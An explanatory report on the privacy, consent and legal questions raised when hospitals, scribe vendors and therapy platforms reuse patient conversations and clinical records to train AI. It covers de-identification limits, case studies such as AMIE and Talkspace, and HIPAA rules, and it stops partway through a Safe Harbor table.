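# Reusing Patient Conversations and Clinical Records to Build AI: Privacy, Consent and the Rules

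## What health dialogue corpora are and what can go wrong when they are reused

A health dialogue corpus is a collection of conversations about health, in text or audio, between patients and clinicians, counsellors or chatbots. Some corpora contain recorded consultations or therapy sessions. Others contain messages that patients sent through a hospital's website, or questions that people posted on a medical forum. Most of these conversations took place so that someone could get treatment, but developers want to use them to train and test software that writes clinical notes, drafts replies to patients or answers health questions. This is called secondary use, which means using health data for a purpose other than the care that produced it. The data custodian, which is the organisation that holds the data, such as a hospital, usually decides whether to allow it.

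Until recently most visits left behind only a note. Now software called an ambient scribe can record the consultation, turn the audio into a transcript with the speakers labelled, and draft the note from the transcript. Clinics are adopting scribes quickly, and according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), mental health providers are increasingly recording sessions too. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) studied 17 family physicians around Toronto who had experience with scribes, and shadowed five of them, for *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*. They point out that physicians used to keep asides and off-the-record remarks out of the permanent record. A transcript or recording preserves these remarks, and a complaint or malpractice case could expose them.

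### What the corpora contain

Real consultations are rarely made public. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 13 datasets of conversations between patients and clinicians. Seven were simulated, several with actors or medical students, and four came from online medical forums. Only one came from real clinical encounters, 162 consultations at an Indian teaching hospital, and it is not publicly available. Hospitals and companies hold the real conversations, so a developer who wants them has to ask one of these holders for access.

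The custodian often hands over more than the conversations. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) draws on 610,000 messages from the patient portal of an academic hospital in the eastern United States. Its researchers built 146,000 pairs of patient messages and clinician replies from these, and attached a summary of the patient's chart to each pair, covering age range, gender, current problems, medications and up to ten recent encounters. *Longitudinal and Multimodal Recording System to Capture Real-World Patient-Clinician Conversations*, a study protocol from the Mayo Clinic, goes further and links audio and 360-degree video to surveys and health records.

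Personal details are harder to remove from conversations than from tables. A table of diagnoses has a column for each kind of fact, so a custodian can delete the column that holds the names, but speech has no such structure. According to *DialogPII* (Roller, Czehmann and colleagues, 2026), dialogue is also harder to clean than a discharge summary because it contains broken sentences, interruptions and things people had not planned to mention. The researchers wrote synthetic dialogues for training software that finds personal details, and found the usual categories for medical documents too narrow. Their scheme has 19 types of detail, including professions, social relationships and product names. It covers indirect clues to identity only in part, because annotators struggle to mark them consistently.

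Conversations also include information about people other than the patient. One physician in the Toronto study described a man who mentioned that his wife's leg hurt too, and the scribe put her leg pain in his note. Jaiswal and colleagues write that relatives in India routinely speak on the patient's behalf. Software that looks only for disease names can't tell whose condition is being described. In *Context-Aware Classification and Grading of Sensitive Information in Online Conversational Health Data*, Yan and Liu (2026) give the example of "I have tested positive" and "My mother has tested positive", which attribute the same result to different people. The Mayo Clinic researchers ask adult guests for verbal consent and do not record if a minor is in the room. A children's hospital could not adopt that rule for its scribe because its patients are minors.

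Audio recordings also contain the speaker's voice, which can identify them even after their name is deleted from the transcript. The Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, governs most providers and insurers. It lists voice prints among the identifiers that a custodian must remove under one of its de-identification standards.

### An invented exchange

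A direct identifier, such as a name or record number, can identify a person by itself, while quasi-identifiers, such as age, district and occupation, can do so only in combination. In the invented exchange below, the right-hand column marks both kinds of identifier, along with sensitive facts and details about third parties.

| Line | Speaker | Words on the recording | What they reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
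| 1 | Doctor | "Morning, Mrs Tasker. Is 555-0142 still the best number?" | Direct identifiers: surname, phone number |
| 2 | Patient | "Not in school hours. I'm the principal at Pell Harbor High, I can't pick up." | Quasi-identifiers: occupation, workplace, town |
| 3 | Doctor | "How's the sertraline, now you've stopped drinking?" | Sensitive facts: an antidepressant, past drinking |
| 4 | Patient | "Better. I turned 47 last week and toasted it with lemonade." | Quasi-identifiers: age, approximate birthday |
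| 5 | Husband | "Her brother Ray never managed it. The ferry company let him go." | Third party: the brother's name, drinking, former employer and dismissal |
| 6 | Patient | "I've had the twins to think about. They were on the bus that went off the bridge, and one still can't hear properly." | Quasi-identifiers: twins, a crash that made the news. Third party: a child's injury |
| 7 | Doctor | "Let's repeat the liver tests." | Sensitive fact: possible liver damage |

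Even if a careful editor removes the direct identifiers (the surname, the phone number and Ray's name) and the names of the school and the town, the transcript still describes a 47-year-old high school principal who takes an antidepressant, used to drink, and has twins, one of them hard of hearing since a bus went off a bridge. A newspaper report of the crash would narrow the search to a few families, and her neighbours would recognise her without one. The transcript also still includes her brother's drinking and dismissal, although he wasn't present for the conversation.

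US regulators have long known about this problem. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as "former president of the State University". Deleting the standard identifiers from that record is not enough, because the custodian would know that the occupation still identifies the patient.

Less obvious details can also reveal things about a patient. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the invented example of a note that has lost its birth date and postcode but still reads "pregnant and loves dressage". A reader can infer that the patient is an adult woman who probably lives in a wealthy neighbourhood. The researchers took 222,949 notes from a New York hospital, removed the identifiers with a standard tool, and trained a small language model to guess which borough each patient lived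 in. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the model scored 58.6 from the diagnosis alone and 78.4 from the de-identified note. It scored 82.8 with the identifiers left in, so removing them made little difference. A borough is much less identifying than a name. Transcripts would probably reveal more than these notes, because doctors leave details out when they write notes, but the experiment did not include conversations.

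### Why one file can have two legal statuses

De-identification is the removal or replacement of identifying details. US law defines it more narrowly, requiring the data to meet one of two HIPAA standards. One requires removing 18 listed kinds of identifier and having no actual knowledge that the remaining data identifies anyone. The other requires a qualified expert to document a finding that the risk of identification is very small. Pseudonymisation replaces identifiers with codes that someone can link back to the person using separately held information. Anonymisation goes further, so that nobody can identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used. Re-identification means linking a de-identified record or transcript back to the person it describes.

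"De-identified" and "anonymous" have different legal meanings, although people often use them interchangeably. The Privacy Rule stops restricting health data once they are properly de-identified, even though HHS accepts that a "very small" risk of identification remains. Under the EU's European Health Data Space Regulation, which starts to apply in stages from March 2027, data derived from patients count as non-personal only once they no longer relate to an identified or identifiable person.

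US and European law can classify the same transcript differently. Suppose a hospital has a transcript about a sprained ankle, a more ordinary case than Mrs Tasker's. The hospital deletes every listed identifier, replaces the name with a random code, and keeps a private list that matches codes to patients. HIPAA permits such a code as long as the hospital does not derive it from information about the patient or disclose how to reverse it. In the United States the file is de-identified, and the hospital may share it. Under European law the hospital has only pseudonymised it. Because the hospital can still use the list to identify the patient, the transcript remains personal data in its hands, with all the duties that follow. Whether a company that receives the file without the list also holds personal data is a harder question, and depends on what that company could reasonably do to identify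 the patient.

Professional ethics adds duties that don't depend on either definition. The American Medical Association (AMA) holds in its ethics code that nobody can guarantee anonymity, and that everyone who accesses de-identified patient data takes on the duties of care that came with it. The AMA prohibits re-identifying patients without their express consent, except in rare cases that serve the patient's own health.

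### Four harms that need different remedies

People who argue about reuse often use the word "privacy" to cover several different complaints. These complaints have different causes, and fixing one may not fix another.

Using patients' data without permission wrongs them even if the data never leave a secure server. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, November 2026) describes a lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. The plaintiffs allege that recordings of visits went to the servers of Abridge, the hospital's scribe vendor, which used them to improve its products. The parent who brought the case, whose two children had received care there, including mental health care, claims that nobody mentioned the recording. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations, and no court has tested them. The parent's objection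 does not depend on anyone recognising a child in the data, so notice and consent might address it, but better redaction would not.

Re-identification happens when someone who has the transcripts works out who is speaking. The attacker may be a stranger with a database or a colleague who knows the family. Jiang and colleagues also tested an attack that used a database. They used their model's predictions of sex, borough, insurance and other attributes to look patients up in a complete list of the hospital's patients, and estimated the chance of picking the right patient at 0.34% at most. That chance is small, but about 37 times higher than with guessing the most common value of each attribute. Real attackers would seldom have the complete list, though they might know other things about the patient that the experiment left out.

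A trained model can reveal patient information even if no outsider sees the corpus, because it can retain particular training text or facts and later reproduce them. This is called memorisation. For example, someone who prompted the model with a few details about a patient, such as a job as a school principal and a bus crash, might get back details of that patient's drinking. Another attack, membership inference, tries only to establish whether a given person's data were in the training set. If the corpus came from an addiction clinic, confirming this already discloses something private about the person. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which presents a tool that replaces identifiers in clinical notes with invented ones, lists membership inference among the attacks that the tool does not defeat by itself. A custodian therefore has to examine the model as well as the data.

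Inferences from health data can harm groups even when nobody is identified. Stanford HAI's *De-Identifying Medical Patient Data Doesn't Protect Our Privacy* (2021) relays a warning from researchers at Harvard and Duke that drug companies could use traded de-identified records to find physicians likely to prescribe a particular medicine and market to them, which could drive overuse and push up prices. The people who then pay more may never have been in the dataset. An insurer that learned which illnesses cluster in which neighbourhoods could harm a whole district in a similar way. These are warnings about what could happen, so the evidence is weaker than for re-identification, which researchers have carried out. Removing identifiers offers no protection against these harms, so only limits on what the recipient may do with the data would help.

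### The hospital group and its vendor

Imagine an American hospital group that holds transcripts of 100,000 recorded visits. The company that supplies its ambient scribe asks to train a model on them, and offers to remove the names first. Under HIPAA the company is a business associate, meaning that it handles identifiable health information on the group's behalf under a contract. Even the offer to remove names needs checking, because HHS lets a business associate de-identify patient data only as far as that contract authorises. Somebody at the group now has to answer the request, and the decisions come in roughly this order:

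1. Establish where the transcripts came from, what staff told patients at the time, whether the audio still exists, and what the vendor means to build.
2. Work out which laws apply, in the United States and anywhere else the group treats patients or sends data, and what they allow.
3. Decide whether to ask patients, in what form, and what to do about relatives who spoke or came up in conversation.
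4. Settle the terms of the contract, with an eye to the disputes that similar arrangements have caused.
5. Choose which details to remove from the text and any audio, and measure how many the tools miss.
6. Estimate how likely re-identification remains, and decide whether that is acceptable.
7. Test whether the trained model reveals anything about the patients.
8. Control who has access, and plan for patients who withdraw and recipients who break the rules.

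The answers affect one another. For instance, successful de-identification takes the transcripts outside the Privacy Rule, so what the group removes can change whether US law requires it to ask patients. The group can also refuse at any stage, including after training if the model repeats what patients said.

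## Tracing where a corpus came from and what it is used to build

The hospital group has to know what data it holds before it looks up any law. Conversations often pass through several organisations between the consulting room and a trained model, and the people who handle them later may not know what staff told patients when recording began. The group needs to find out who made the recordings and why, who has held them since, and what each recipient did with them. It should ask for documents, because nobody can check a salesperson's spoken assurance years later.

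| Question | Documents that should answer it |
|---|---|
| Who recorded the conversations, where, and between which dates? | Export logs from the recording system; a list of the clinics that used it |
| What did patients understand the recording to be for? | The notice, consent form or privacy policy in force on the day of each visit |
| Who holds copies now, including audio? | The vendor's contract, its list of subcontractors, its deletion records |
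| Who else has received the data, and on what terms? | Licences, data use agreements, papers from any merger or sale |
| Who has altered the data, and how? | Transcription instructions; the de-identification report, with the software version |
| What will the developer build, and which data does each step need? | A written project plan that names the model and the stage of training |

Collection dates are easy to overlook. Hospitals and companies revise their consent forms, so a corpus collected over ten years may include records from patients who agreed to quite different things.

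### What the conversations do in training

"Training a model" can refer to several processes that need different data. In pretraining, a developer trains a base model on an enormous collection of general text, which can include conversations from public web pages that nobody specifically chose. In fine-tuning, a developer trains a base model further on a smaller collection chosen for a task, such as replying to patients.

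Companies don't always distinguish between building a base model and fine-tuning one. Jon Cohen, chief executive of the online therapy company Talkspace, told investors in August 2025 that it was building "foundational" language models from its own de-identified clinical data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Talkspace boosts AI investments, plans to build out behavioral health LLMs*. Speaking to TD Securities, an investment bank, he described a model fine-tuned on the company's database "on top of other LLMs". The second description is more useful to a custodian because it shows that the model is built on someone else's. The custodian should then ask whether the transcripts also pass through that company's systems.

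Training a speech recognition system requires audio matched to the words spoken. *Speech recognition for medical conversations* (Chiu, Tripathi and colleagues, 2017) describes early Google systems trained on about 14,000 hours of recorded visits. The best system got 18.3% of words wrong. Another did worse on patients (23.3%) than on doctors (17.4%), possibly because the recorder sat closer to the doctor. Transcribers had silenced personal details in the audio and tagged them in the text, and the researchers discarded every speaker's turn that contained a tag. The researchers still built a working system without those turns, but they needed recordings of patients' voices to do it. A vendor that only wants to improve how its software drafts notes may be able to work from text, in which case the group can keep the audio.

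Developers also hold back some conversations to test a model on material it has not seen. Chiu and colleagues set aside 100 visits with 100 different doctors, then removed every other visit with those doctors from the training data, which left 76,000 visits for training. Test conversations do not shape the model unless the developer later tunes it against the results. But the developer's staff may read them, so the transcripts still need protection even if they are licensed only for testing.

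Finally, a model can generate synthetic dialogues, which are invented consultations that developers use for further training. The label "synthetic" can be misleading because the model that invented the patients may have been trained on data from real ones, as Google's AMIE was.

### Recordings kept by scribe vendors

A cloud-based ambient scribe sends patients' words to the vendor from the first visit. Vendors differ in how long they keep the audio and transcript, and in what else their contracts let them do with them. The hospital group's vendor is asking permission now, but the group should also find out whether the vendor has already used the recordings to improve its product. The plaintiffs in the Dayton Children's case allege that Abridge did this, and the hospital disputes it.

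Developers were building note-writing software from recorded visits well before ambient scribes became common. *Towards an Automated SOAP Note* (2020) used a proprietary collection of 10,000 hours of transcribed visits, along with the audio and the notes that people had written from the transcripts. (A SOAP note has standard sections for the patient's account, the findings, the assessment and the plan.) The researchers trained language components on all the transcripts and used 8,130 visits to teach software which part of the note each remark belonged in. Annotators with jobs such as medical transcription and billing labelled the data, so a custodian tracing a similar corpus should ask who has read it as well as where it has been stored.

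In the recordings used for *Personalized Clinical Note Generation from Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2024), doctors sometimes gave the scribe instructions directly, and might dictate part of the history before the patient came in or after the patient left. The paper gives the example "Jane is a pleasant 50 year old female". A patient who agreed to have a conversation recorded might not expect the file to include remarks they never heard.

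### Real visits licensed to Google

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system from Google that interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, report that specialists rated it above primary care physicians on 30 of 32 measures in consultations with actors playing patients. Its training data included 98,919 transcripts of real visits in the United States, nearly the same number as the hospital group holds. The visits spanned ten years and involved more than 1,000 clinicians in 51 specialties. Google licensed the transcripts in de-identified form from an unnamed "dialogue research organization".

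The researchers kept only conversations between doctors and patients, deleted transcribers' notes about laughter and inaudible speech, and split the data into 89,027 conversations for training and 9,892 for validation. They then trained AMIE to predict what the doctor or the patient would say next, using about three turns from each speaker per conversation. The transcripts came with the patient's demographics, the reason for the visit and the type of diagnosis, and the researchers included this information when training AMIE to predict the patient's turns. A licence for transcripts can therefore also cover parts of the patient's record.

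Google probably took these transcripts from the collection it had used for speech recognition eight years earlier, or from a later version of it. Chiu and colleagues also bought from a "dialogue research organization", and had recordings of about 90,000 visits. They report that the supplier put a recorder in the clinic with the patient's consent. Google Research said in *Understanding Medical Conversations* that its aim then was to help doctors and scribes write notes. If the collection is the same, Google went from using the recordings for note-taking software to using them to train a system that does part of the doctor's job. Only the supplier's original consent form could show whether patients who agreed to be recorded also agreed to this later use.

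AMIE's developers found two weaknesses in the real transcripts, which Karthikesalingam and Natarajan (2024) also explain for general readers in *AMIE*. First, the transcripts covered only the conditions and reasons for visiting that patients happened to come in with, 168 in the licensed set. Second, they were noisy, because people interrupt each other, joke, use slang, leave sentences unfinished and refer to things that a reader cannot see. For example, "Does it hurt when I press here?" makes sense in an examination room but is a poor training example for a chatbot that cannot touch a patient.

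To fill the gaps, the team had AMIE practise on invented patients:

1. For each condition, software retrieved 60 web passages about who gets it, its symptoms and its treatment. A language model discarded the irrelevant ones, and AMIE wrote a patient's story from the rest.
2. AMIE played the patient, the doctor and a moderator who decided when the consultation was over.
3. AMIE also played a critic who knew the right diagnosis and gave the doctor feedback. The doctor then started again with the same patient, and the team repeated this step twice.
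4. The team discarded dialogues that had failed to reach an accurate diagnosis, and used the others in the next round of fine-tuning.

Each round produced 11,686 dialogues covering 5,230 conditions. These were much tidier than real visits, averaging about 21 turns rather than 150, partly because the team wanted AMIE to work by text chat. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the invented patients lacked the full range of backgrounds, personalities and motives. In simulated tests, AMIE struggled with patients who had low English literacy.

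In the first round of fine-tuning, AMIE trained on the real transcripts and other fixed datasets. The simulated dialogues were added to this data afterwards, so the model that generated them had already learned from real patients' conversations. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) describes a later version, for which another Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, rewrote the original dialogues, both real and simulated, because the real ones were "particularly noisy". A rewritten consultation may look synthetic to whoever receives it next, but may still contain content from a real visit. If the vendor offers the hospital group a plan that uses "only synthetic data", the group should ask what data the generating model was trained on and whether any of the dialogues began as transcripts of real visits.

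### Therapy and counselling platforms

Talkspace is the best-documented example of a platform reusing its own sessions, mostly because its chief executive, Cohen, has discussed the plan with investors. The company stores text, video and audio messages between clients and therapists. Proof News' *Woman’s Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court* reports that Cohen put the archive at 8 billion words, 140 million messages and 6.2 million assessments. In June 2026 the company released Tee, a chatbot for people who want to talk through their problems. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which interviewed Cohen, says Tee was built from about 450 million pieces of therapy data, including diagnoses, treatment goals and appointment notes. That figure does not necessarily conflict with Cohen's 140 million messages, because the two are counts of different things.

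Talkspace has been vaguer with customers than with investors about Tee's training data. When it launched Tee, Talkspace (2026) called it a fine-tuned model but did not say what data it had used for the tuning. The company's public page on its AI, *AI supports high-quality, human-first care*, describes software that drafts session notes and scans messages for signs of self-harm, but also omits Tee's training data.

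It is less clear what the clients agreed to. According to the Chamber's article, users had consented to share the data. Proof News found that users accept a privacy policy that lets Talkspace use their chats, audio and video to "develop new products". The policy lets European Union residents opt out of some processing. Americans can ask the company to delete their data but have no similar opt-out. If the Chamber meant acceptance of this policy, that consent is much weaker than a separate agreement to let the data train a chatbot. In 2022 Talkspace's chief legal officer wrote to senators worried about data going to technology companies that it used treatment data strictly "for therapeutic purposes". The company could argue that a mental health chatbot is therapeutic, but a client who read that statement in 2022 is unlikely to have expected the data to be used to build one.

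Talkspace has also reused transcripts more than once. HIT Consultant (2023) describes an earlier model, built with researchers at New York University, that looked for suicide risk in messages. Its developers trained it on anonymised transcripts from clients who, by that account, had consented. Talkspace later retrained it on newer messages, and Cohen reported that its accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. The benefit may be real. He said the model was retrained because the way people talk changes, a reason that applies to most conversational software. A custodian who approves "training a model" should therefore specify whether that covers one round of training or continued retraining on new patients' transcripts.

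The evidence on other platforms is weaker. Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous (2026), in *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data*, cite a STAT News report suggesting that Lyra Health, which provides therapy through employers, used de-identified therapy transcripts to develop its chatbot. Lyra Health's website describes its AI as "trained on high-quality data", which neither confirms nor contradicts the report. Larrauri and colleagues also name Headspace and Spring Health as adding generative AI, but write that the sources of their training data remain unclear. Adding a chatbot does not prove that a company trained it on its clients' sessions. The paper's broader complaint, that digital mental health platforms largely rely on people clicking "I agree" to terms few of them read, is easier to support. Someone whose employer provides the service may have to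 accept those terms or go without care.

A platform's archive can change hands without its clients doing anything. Universal Health Services, a hospital operator, completed its $835 million purchase of Talkspace in August 2026 (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *‘A game changer’: UHS closes $835M Talkspace acquisition*). *Sword Health to acquire Headspace* (Hughes, 2026) reported a similar deal the same month, which the companies expected to close in September. Before its sale, Talkspace had left open the possibility of licensing its trained models to other organisations (Behavioral Health Business, 2025, *Talkspace Has Big Plans for Its LLMs*). A licensee would receive a model shaped by transcripts, though it might never see the transcripts themselves. Courts can also force a transfer. When a nurse practitioner sued her former employer for discrimination, its lawyers obtained her messages to her Talkspace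 therapist through a court order, according to Proof News.

### Counselling sessions collected for release

Some corpora have a much simpler history. AI Hub, a South Korean platform that publishes datasets for AI development, offers transcripts of 1,661 counselling sessions. Yang and Ha (2026) report in *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling* that, according to the dataset's official guideline, its makers explained the project to participants and obtained consent to use their personal information when they built the dataset. They replaced names, addresses, schools, hospitals and other details with labels. They also disguised voices and masked details in the audio, but privacy rules still prevented its release, so only the text is public.

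The sessions cover depression, anxiety and addiction, with a smaller comparison group. The released package includes models that predict each of the three conditions from a transcript, with 67% to 74% accuracy, and a model that summarises sessions. Yang and Ha ran automatic checks on 139 of its summaries, and 41% triggered a warning for content that the source might not support. These warnings flag summaries for human review and are not confirmed errors, but a well-documented dataset can still produce a model that isn't ready for clinical use.

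The hospital group cannot change how its own transcripts were collected. Its patients came for treatment, and anything they were told about recording was probably about their notes. AI Hub is still a useful comparison, because a vendor that objects to the group's terms could collect new conversations from volunteers who know how the conversations will be used.

### Exchanges copied from websites

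MedDialog-CN is a large collection of Chinese consultations from 2010 to 2020 that researchers copied from haodf.com, a website where patients consult doctors online. Yan and Liu use the 69,550 cases from 2020 to test whether language models can judge how sensitive a remark is. Researchers have built English-language collections in the same way from HealthCareMagic, another site where doctors answer patients' questions.

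MedDialog-CN hides patients' names, but each case comes with its hospital, its department and the web address of the original page. While that page remains online, anyone can read whatever it still displays. A custodian who inherits a web-scraped corpus should delete these addresses from any working copy and keep them separately as evidence of origin. The custodian also needs the website's terms from the time of copying, because public access to a page does not show that copying it was permitted. A patient who described a rash to a doctor in 2012 was asking for advice and could not have expected a language model to learn from the answer.

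### Questions typed into chatbots

People now take many of the same questions to chatbots. An interviewee in KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* passed on an estimate from OpenAI engineers that 5% to 10% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users relied on it for mental health support, which would be 40 to 80 million people. Even if this second-hand figure is several times too high, these conversations would far outnumber the licensed transcripts behind AMIE. KFF Health News also found about 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store.

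Whether a provider may train on these conversations depends on the product, the type of account, the user's settings and the terms in force at the time. Anyone offered a corpus of chatbot conversations should ask for a dated copy of the terms and a record of each user's settings, rather than rely on marketing language. ClearHealthCosts (2026) quotes a description of Ash, a therapy chatbot from the company Slingshot, as an AI that "learns from everything you say". This could mean that Ash remembers what a user says in order to help that user, which is part of the service, or that Slingshot trains the next version on it, which is secondary use. The same description attributes Ash's abilities to "proprietary expert data", which could mean anything from textbooks to therapy sessions.

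### What an outsider cannot check

Companies also sell ready-made collections of medical conversations. One listing, *2000 Hours Real Doctor-Patient Conversations*, offers recordings from clinics and telehealth visits for speech recognition, note generation and fine-tuning. Unidata, another seller, attributes its recordings to "a partner" that collected them from "real-world medical communication sources", which is too vague for a buyer to trace any consent forms. The buyer can also be unknown. WHYY's *The future of AI-powered therapy is here and mostly unregulated* describes a website that offered money for audio of therapy sessions without revealing who owned it. The chair of the American Psychological Association's Mental Health Technology Committee suspected that the buyer was training a chatbot.

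Publication in a scientific journal does not necessarily make a corpus traceable. The referees' reports on the later AMIE paper are public, as *Peer Review File Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*. One referee noted that only some of the question-answering and summarisation data were open, so that "the quality of medical dialogues and preference pairs cannot be verified directly". (Preference pairs are pairs of responses, one marked as better, that developers use to adjust a model.) The researchers agreed, but said they could not share the rest because of its "commercial nature". They did give the referees a working version of AMIE, and eventually agreed to release all 120 test scenarios. These steps made it easier to judge how AMIE behaves, but they do not let a reader trace the training conversations. AMIE has since been tested in a real clinic, and *A prospective clinical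 feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) again lists only some of the development datasets as open.

The hospital group has more leverage than those referees because it can withhold the data until the vendor answers. It can also ask whether the vendor needs the transcripts at all. Two of the AMIE referees noticed that newer general-purpose models, without AMIE's medical training or added components, often matched or beat older models that had both. That comparison did not isolate the effect of the real transcripts, so it doesn't show how much they helped. The vendor could test this more directly by fine-tuning one copy of its model on a small approved sample and having clinicians compare its notes with those from an unmodified copy, without knowing which copy wrote which. If the clinicians can't tell the difference, the group has little reason to release the remaining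 transcripts.

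## Checking what United States law allows

The United States has no single law on health data. HIPAA regulates only certain organisations, so it may protect a remark about an antidepressant in a hospital's transcript but not the same remark in a chatbot's log. A custodian therefore needs to establish who holds the conversations, whether they still identify patients, and what the developer wants to do with them.

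### Does HIPAA cover the holder?

The Privacy Rule applies to "covered entities" and their business associates. Covered entities are health plans, clearinghouses that process claims, and providers that carry out certain standard transactions electronically, such as billing insurers. The hospital group is a covered entity. A therapist who takes only cash may not be, and a company that offers a chatbot directly to the public usually isn't. If the group's scribe vendor also sold a symptom-checking app to consumers, HIPAA would govern its hospital recordings but not the app's chats.

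Protected health information (PHI) is information about someone's health, care or payment for care that identifies them or could reasonably be used to do so. It can be in any medium, so both the audio and the transcript of a conversation count. HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) gives the example of a phone book, which is not PHI because it contains no health information. The same names would be PHI in a list of a clinic's patients. Protection lasts for 50 years after a patient's death, so it can still cover old recordings.

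HHS finalised a revision of the Privacy Rule in November 2026, nearly six years after proposing it (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) lists the main changes: patients get their records within 15 days, transfers to personal health apps are free, and more sharing with social services is allowed. The revision takes effect on 19 January 2027, with compliance due by 19 July (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*), so the older text still applies in December 2026. The original proposal reworded the definition of "health care operations", which matters for training models. A custodian whose project runs into 2027 should ask a lawyer to compare the two versions.

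### Training on transcripts that identify patients

A covered entity may use or disclose PHI only where the Privacy Rule permits it, and no permission mentions AI. The closest permission covers health care operations and does not require patients to sign anything. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, includes quality improvement in these operations, provided that producing generalisable knowledge is not the main purpose of any study. A hospital that tuned a model on data from its own visits to reduce errors in its own notes could reasonably call this quality improvement. The argument gets weaker as the model serves more people outside the hospital.

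A vendor acting as a business associate may use PHI only as its contract allows, and the contract generally cannot allow anything the hospital could not do, with two exceptions. The contract may let the vendor use PHI where necessary for the vendor's own "proper management and administration", and may let it combine several customers' data for analyses that relate to those customers' health care operations. A company can usually manage itself without training a new product on identifiable conversations, though a vendor might argue that improving its product is part of managing its business. Combining data to compare note quality across the hospitals that supplied it fits the second exception better than building a model to sell to new customers. The vendor must also return or destroy PHI when the contract ends, if feasible, so it cannot simply keep the transcripts for future training.

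Even for a permitted use, the hospital must make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to the minimum necessary, which is another reason to withhold audio that the vendor doesn't need. The number of transcripts a model needs is less clear, because developers can nearly always find a use for more. Sahha's *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* describes a bill that a Senate committee reported on 4 August 2026. If Congress passes it, HHS would have to write regulations on how the minimum necessary standard applies to data for training and validating AI models.

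If no permission applies, the hospital needs a signed authorisation from each patient. The authorisation must describe the information, the recipient and each purpose, and give an expiry date or event. It must also tell patients that they can revoke it in writing, and that HIPAA may no longer protect the information if the recipient passes it on. The hospital usually cannot make treatment depend on a signature. Under the rule, a general consent form signed at check-in cannot replace an authorisation. If a patient later revokes the authorisation, the hospital does not have to undo what it has already done in reliance on it, which may include training a model.

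Researchers can ask an institutional review board, which reviews research on people, or a similar privacy board to waive authorisation. The board must find that:

- the risk to privacy is minimal, with plans to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as possible, and written assurances against improper reuse;
- the researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver;
- they could not practicably do it without the PHI.

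A company can fund the research, but the project must be designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, which a vendor that only wants a better product would struggle to show. If de-identified transcripts would serve just as well, the project fails the last test. The assurances also fit poorly with the kind of open-ended retraining Talkspace has described. Before any of this, the rule lets researchers look through PHI to prepare a study, provided they remove nothing from the hospital. The vendor's researchers could use such a visit to check whether the transcripts would suit a study.

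A limited data set falls between identifiable and de-identified data. The hospital removes 16 kinds of direct identifier, including names, phone numbers and voice prints, but may keep full dates, towns and postcodes. The recipient signs an agreement not to identify or contact anyone in the data. The data remain PHI, and the hospital may share them only for research, public health or health care operations. A limited data set therefore does not help the vendor if the vendor's purpose is commercial.

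A hospital that receives anything of value from the recipient in exchange for PHI has sold the data, and needs authorisations that tell patients about the payment. HHS explained in 2013 that non-financial benefits count too, so a discount on the scribe software could make the arrangement a sale. A hospital that shares PHI for research may charge only what it costs to prepare and send the data.

### Therapy notes and addiction treatment

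HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, which it defines narrowly as notes in which a mental health professional documents or analyses what people said in a counselling session, kept separate from the rest of the medical record. The definition excludes medication, test results and summaries of diagnosis or progress. A therapist's private file of reflections qualifies, but a transcript that an ambient scribe places in the main record does not, even if it contains every word of the session. If the therapist stores the transcript separately, it is arguable whether it qualifies, because software made it rather than the therapist.

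The hospital needs an authorisation for almost any use of psychotherapy notes. The exceptions include treatment by the therapist who wrote them and the hospital's own programmes for teaching counsellors. They do not include research under a waiver or creating de-identified data, so the rule, read literally, requires an authorisation before the hospital can strip the names from these notes for a vendor.

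A separate federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, protects records from addiction treatment. It covers federally assisted programmes that present themselves as providing such treatment, including specialist units inside general hospitals. HHS revised it in 2024, and programmes had until 16 February 2026 to comply. A patient can now give one consent for all future treatment, payment and health care operations, and the regulation uses HIPAA's standard for de-identification. Counsellors' notes kept apart from the main record require their own consent. Part 2 probably did not apply when Mrs Tasker told her ordinary doctor about her drinking, but it would have if she had made the same remark in the group's addiction clinic. The group should therefore separate that clinic's transcripts before doing anything else with the corpus.

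### Safe Harbor applied to a conversation

Most proposals to train on patients' conversations avoid these restrictions by de-identifying the data. HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard requires the custodian to remove 18 kinds of identifier, which appear in the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*:

- names;
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a postcode if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people;
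- dates more exact than a year, and ages over 89;
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses;
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers;
- vehicle identifiers, device identifiers, web addresses and IP addresses;
- biometric identifiers, "including finger and voice prints";
- full-face photographs and comparable images;
- "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code".

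The list applies to the patient's relatives, employers and household members as well as the patient. It does not require the custodian to remove doctors' names. Partial identifiers such as initials have to go too. Mrs Tasker's conversation shows how the standard works on speech:

| Detail | Treatment under Safe Harbor |
|---|---|
| "Tasker", "Ray", the phone number | Remove |
| "Pell Harbor High" | Remove, as an employer's name and a place smaller than a state |
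| Age 47 | May stay |
| Birthday "last week" | Reveals the date to anyone who knows when the visit took place, so the visit date must go |
| Principal of a high school | Remove if it singles her out |
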